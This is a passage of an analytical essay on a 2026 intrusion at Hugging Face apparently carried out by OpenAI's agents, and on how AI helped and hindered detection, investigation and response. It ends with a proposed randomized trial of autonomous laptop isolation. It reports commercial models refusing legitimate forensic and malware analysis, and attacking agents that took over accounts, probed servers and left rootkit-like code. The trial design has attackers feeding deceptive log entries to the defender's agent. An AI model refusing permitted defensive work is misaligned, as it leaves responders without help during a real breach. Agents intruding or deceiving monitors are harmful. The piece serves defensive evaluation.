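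Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with the detection. The language models that the company uses to triage its security data flagged the intrusion by connecting signals from different systems, which was harder than judging a single alert. Rob Lee, a co-author of the post-mortem, writes for SANS that each early probe was too weak to trigger an escalation. The attacking agents also failed thousands of times, and Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that these failures hid the path that worked. An attacker can apparently flood a defender with irrelevant evidence without meaning to.

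However, the AI seems to have misjudged how serious the attack was. Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), eleven days after its disclosure. According to the summary in ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), the company's security agent connected the signals but didn't rate them as critical, so the system didn't alert the staff on call. This delayed the company, though the summary doesn't specify by how long. A delay fits the disclosure, which says the attacking agents spread over a weekend and lists faster paging, "any day of the week", among later improvements.

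Even one night's delay could have mattered a great deal, because the agents did much of the intrusion work within 13 hours, as Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. Even with the power to contain the attack itself, the security agent might not have acted, since it had not rated the attack as serious enough to wake anyone. Better judgement of severity, or a simple rule to page someone whenever several weak signals point to the same cluster, would have helped more than that power.

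Most benchmarks would miss this kind of failure. ALERT-BENCH, for example, tests only whether an agent escalates or dismisses an alert, so an agent that escalated this attack for someone to read on Monday would score the same as one that woke an analyst on Saturday.

Once the security team was involved, people contained the breach. According to ZenML, they found the faulty dataset software, shut it down and cut off internal network access. Help Net Security reports that Hugging Face had contained the breach before OpenAI got in touch.

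AI was more useful in the investigation. Hugging Face ran language-model agents over more than 17,000 recorded events to build a timeline, find the stolen credentials and separate real damage from false leads. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Nobody repeated the work by hand to check, but the estimate is plausible for so many events. According to ZenML, the model also helped decode hidden data in which the company found about four times as many stolen secrets as in its first search. This may have been the most valuable thing AI did, because any stolen password that a company overlooks could let an intruder return.

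The investigators also had to deal with unintentionally misleading evidence. The attacking agents left pieces of their test's code all over the network, and Lee writes that the team couldn't distinguish them from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. The company therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Some of those machines may have been harmless, but checking each one would have taken time, and a single mistake could have left an intruder inside. A contest that scored only uptime would penalise the rebuild and give no credit for the risk it removed.

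### When the models refused to help

Model safeguards hindered the responders. Hugging Face first sent its logs to leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) also reports that the safeguards blocked malware analysis. ZenML identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese firm Z.ai. It ran the model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

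This problem had already appeared in SIABench, where GPT-5 stopped work on some investigations for policy reasons. Those refusals only lowered a score, but the refusals at Hugging Face delayed the investigation of a real intrusion.

Help Net Security goes too far in saying that effective defence would have been impossible without the switch. The safeguards blocked the analysis of the attack, but there is no sign in the accounts that they stopped anyone from shutting down the faulty software. People could also have analysed some of the logs, though more slowly, and Hugging Face could have replaced every credential without knowing which ones the agents had taken. Still, it called a full reconstruction by hand "impractical", so the refusals would have been a serious problem for a company with no other model.

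The practical advice is to have a capable model ready on the company's own machines before an attack. Hugging Face has some interest in promoting open-weight models, since it hosts them, but it also says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the broader claim that open models necessarily help defenders more than attackers. A SOC can follow the advice without settling that argument. It could test its chosen model on a recording of an old attack, including the malicious commands, to see whether the model refuses.

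The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher traced earlier activity by OpenAI's agents to 13 May. The agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. The researchers who reviewed this activity found no evidence that it led to a breach. A defender would have had to treat a few strange files as important two months before the main attack in July, on a site where users upload files all the time, and a two-day contest cannot test that.

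### A better trial

The attack on Hugging Face is a single case with no comparison group. Before-and-after figures can mislead too. TechTarget's *Datadog shops* reports that Krafton, a video game company, cut its average time to repair a fault from 53.5 minutes to 10.3 as it began using AI assistance, but Krafton engineer Junghun Kim attributed the improvement to years of work on the company's response system, "not some sort of AI magic".

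A better trial would use random assignment. Suppose a SOC wants to know whether its agent should isolate laptops without approval. It could run the same agent for six months under two rules. In one week of each pair, chosen by coin toss, the agent isolates a laptop as soon as it judges that an attack is real. In the other week, it waits for an analyst's approval. Each case stays under the rule that applied when it began, even if the investigation runs into the next week.

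The agent would work on live alerts, with the SOC's usual mixture of faulty rules, odd but innocent behaviour and occasional attacks. Over six months, it would also act alone for about 90 days. At 200 isolations a day, that is the 18,000 actions needed to test for one mistake a month, provided the cases are independent enough.

Real attacks are too rare for the trial to measure how often the agent misses one, and the SOC wouldn't know about all of them. A separate team would stage attacks at random times, using laptops and accounts set aside for the trial. Suppose the SOC stops 85% of these attacks in time when the agent waits for approval and 95% when it acts alone. The trial would need about 140 staged attacks under each rule, or about 11 a week, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. A few people outside the SOC's shifts would know the schedule, so they could stop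 the response before anyone called the police.

The staged attacks should include conditions that contests leave out. The attackers could get a copy of the agent a month beforehand to look for false log entries that deceive it. Some attacks could begin with a few weak probes and resume eight weeks later. Others could use malicious code that a commercial model might refuse to analyse.

Investigators who don't know which rule applied would then review every isolation. They would record whether an attacker controlled the laptop, how long its owner couldn't work, and what the intruder did while the agent waited. They would count analysts' mistakes the same way as the agent's, and include any unnecessary damage done while stopping a real attack. They would also recheck a random sample of the alerts that the agent closed.

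The SOC should publish these results separately instead of combining them into one score. A hospital and a software company could then each apply their own weights to missed attacks, lost working hours and staff time. Before the trial starts, the SOC should also decide what to measure and commit to publishing the results, whatever they are.

Such a trial would be expensive, and results from one company's laptops may not apply to another's, so several SOCs would ideally run it together. The agent's model would have to stay the same for six months, and the vendor would probably be selling a newer one by then. The trial would still show how much harm the approval step prevented and caused, and the SOCs could reuse the staged attacks to test the next model.
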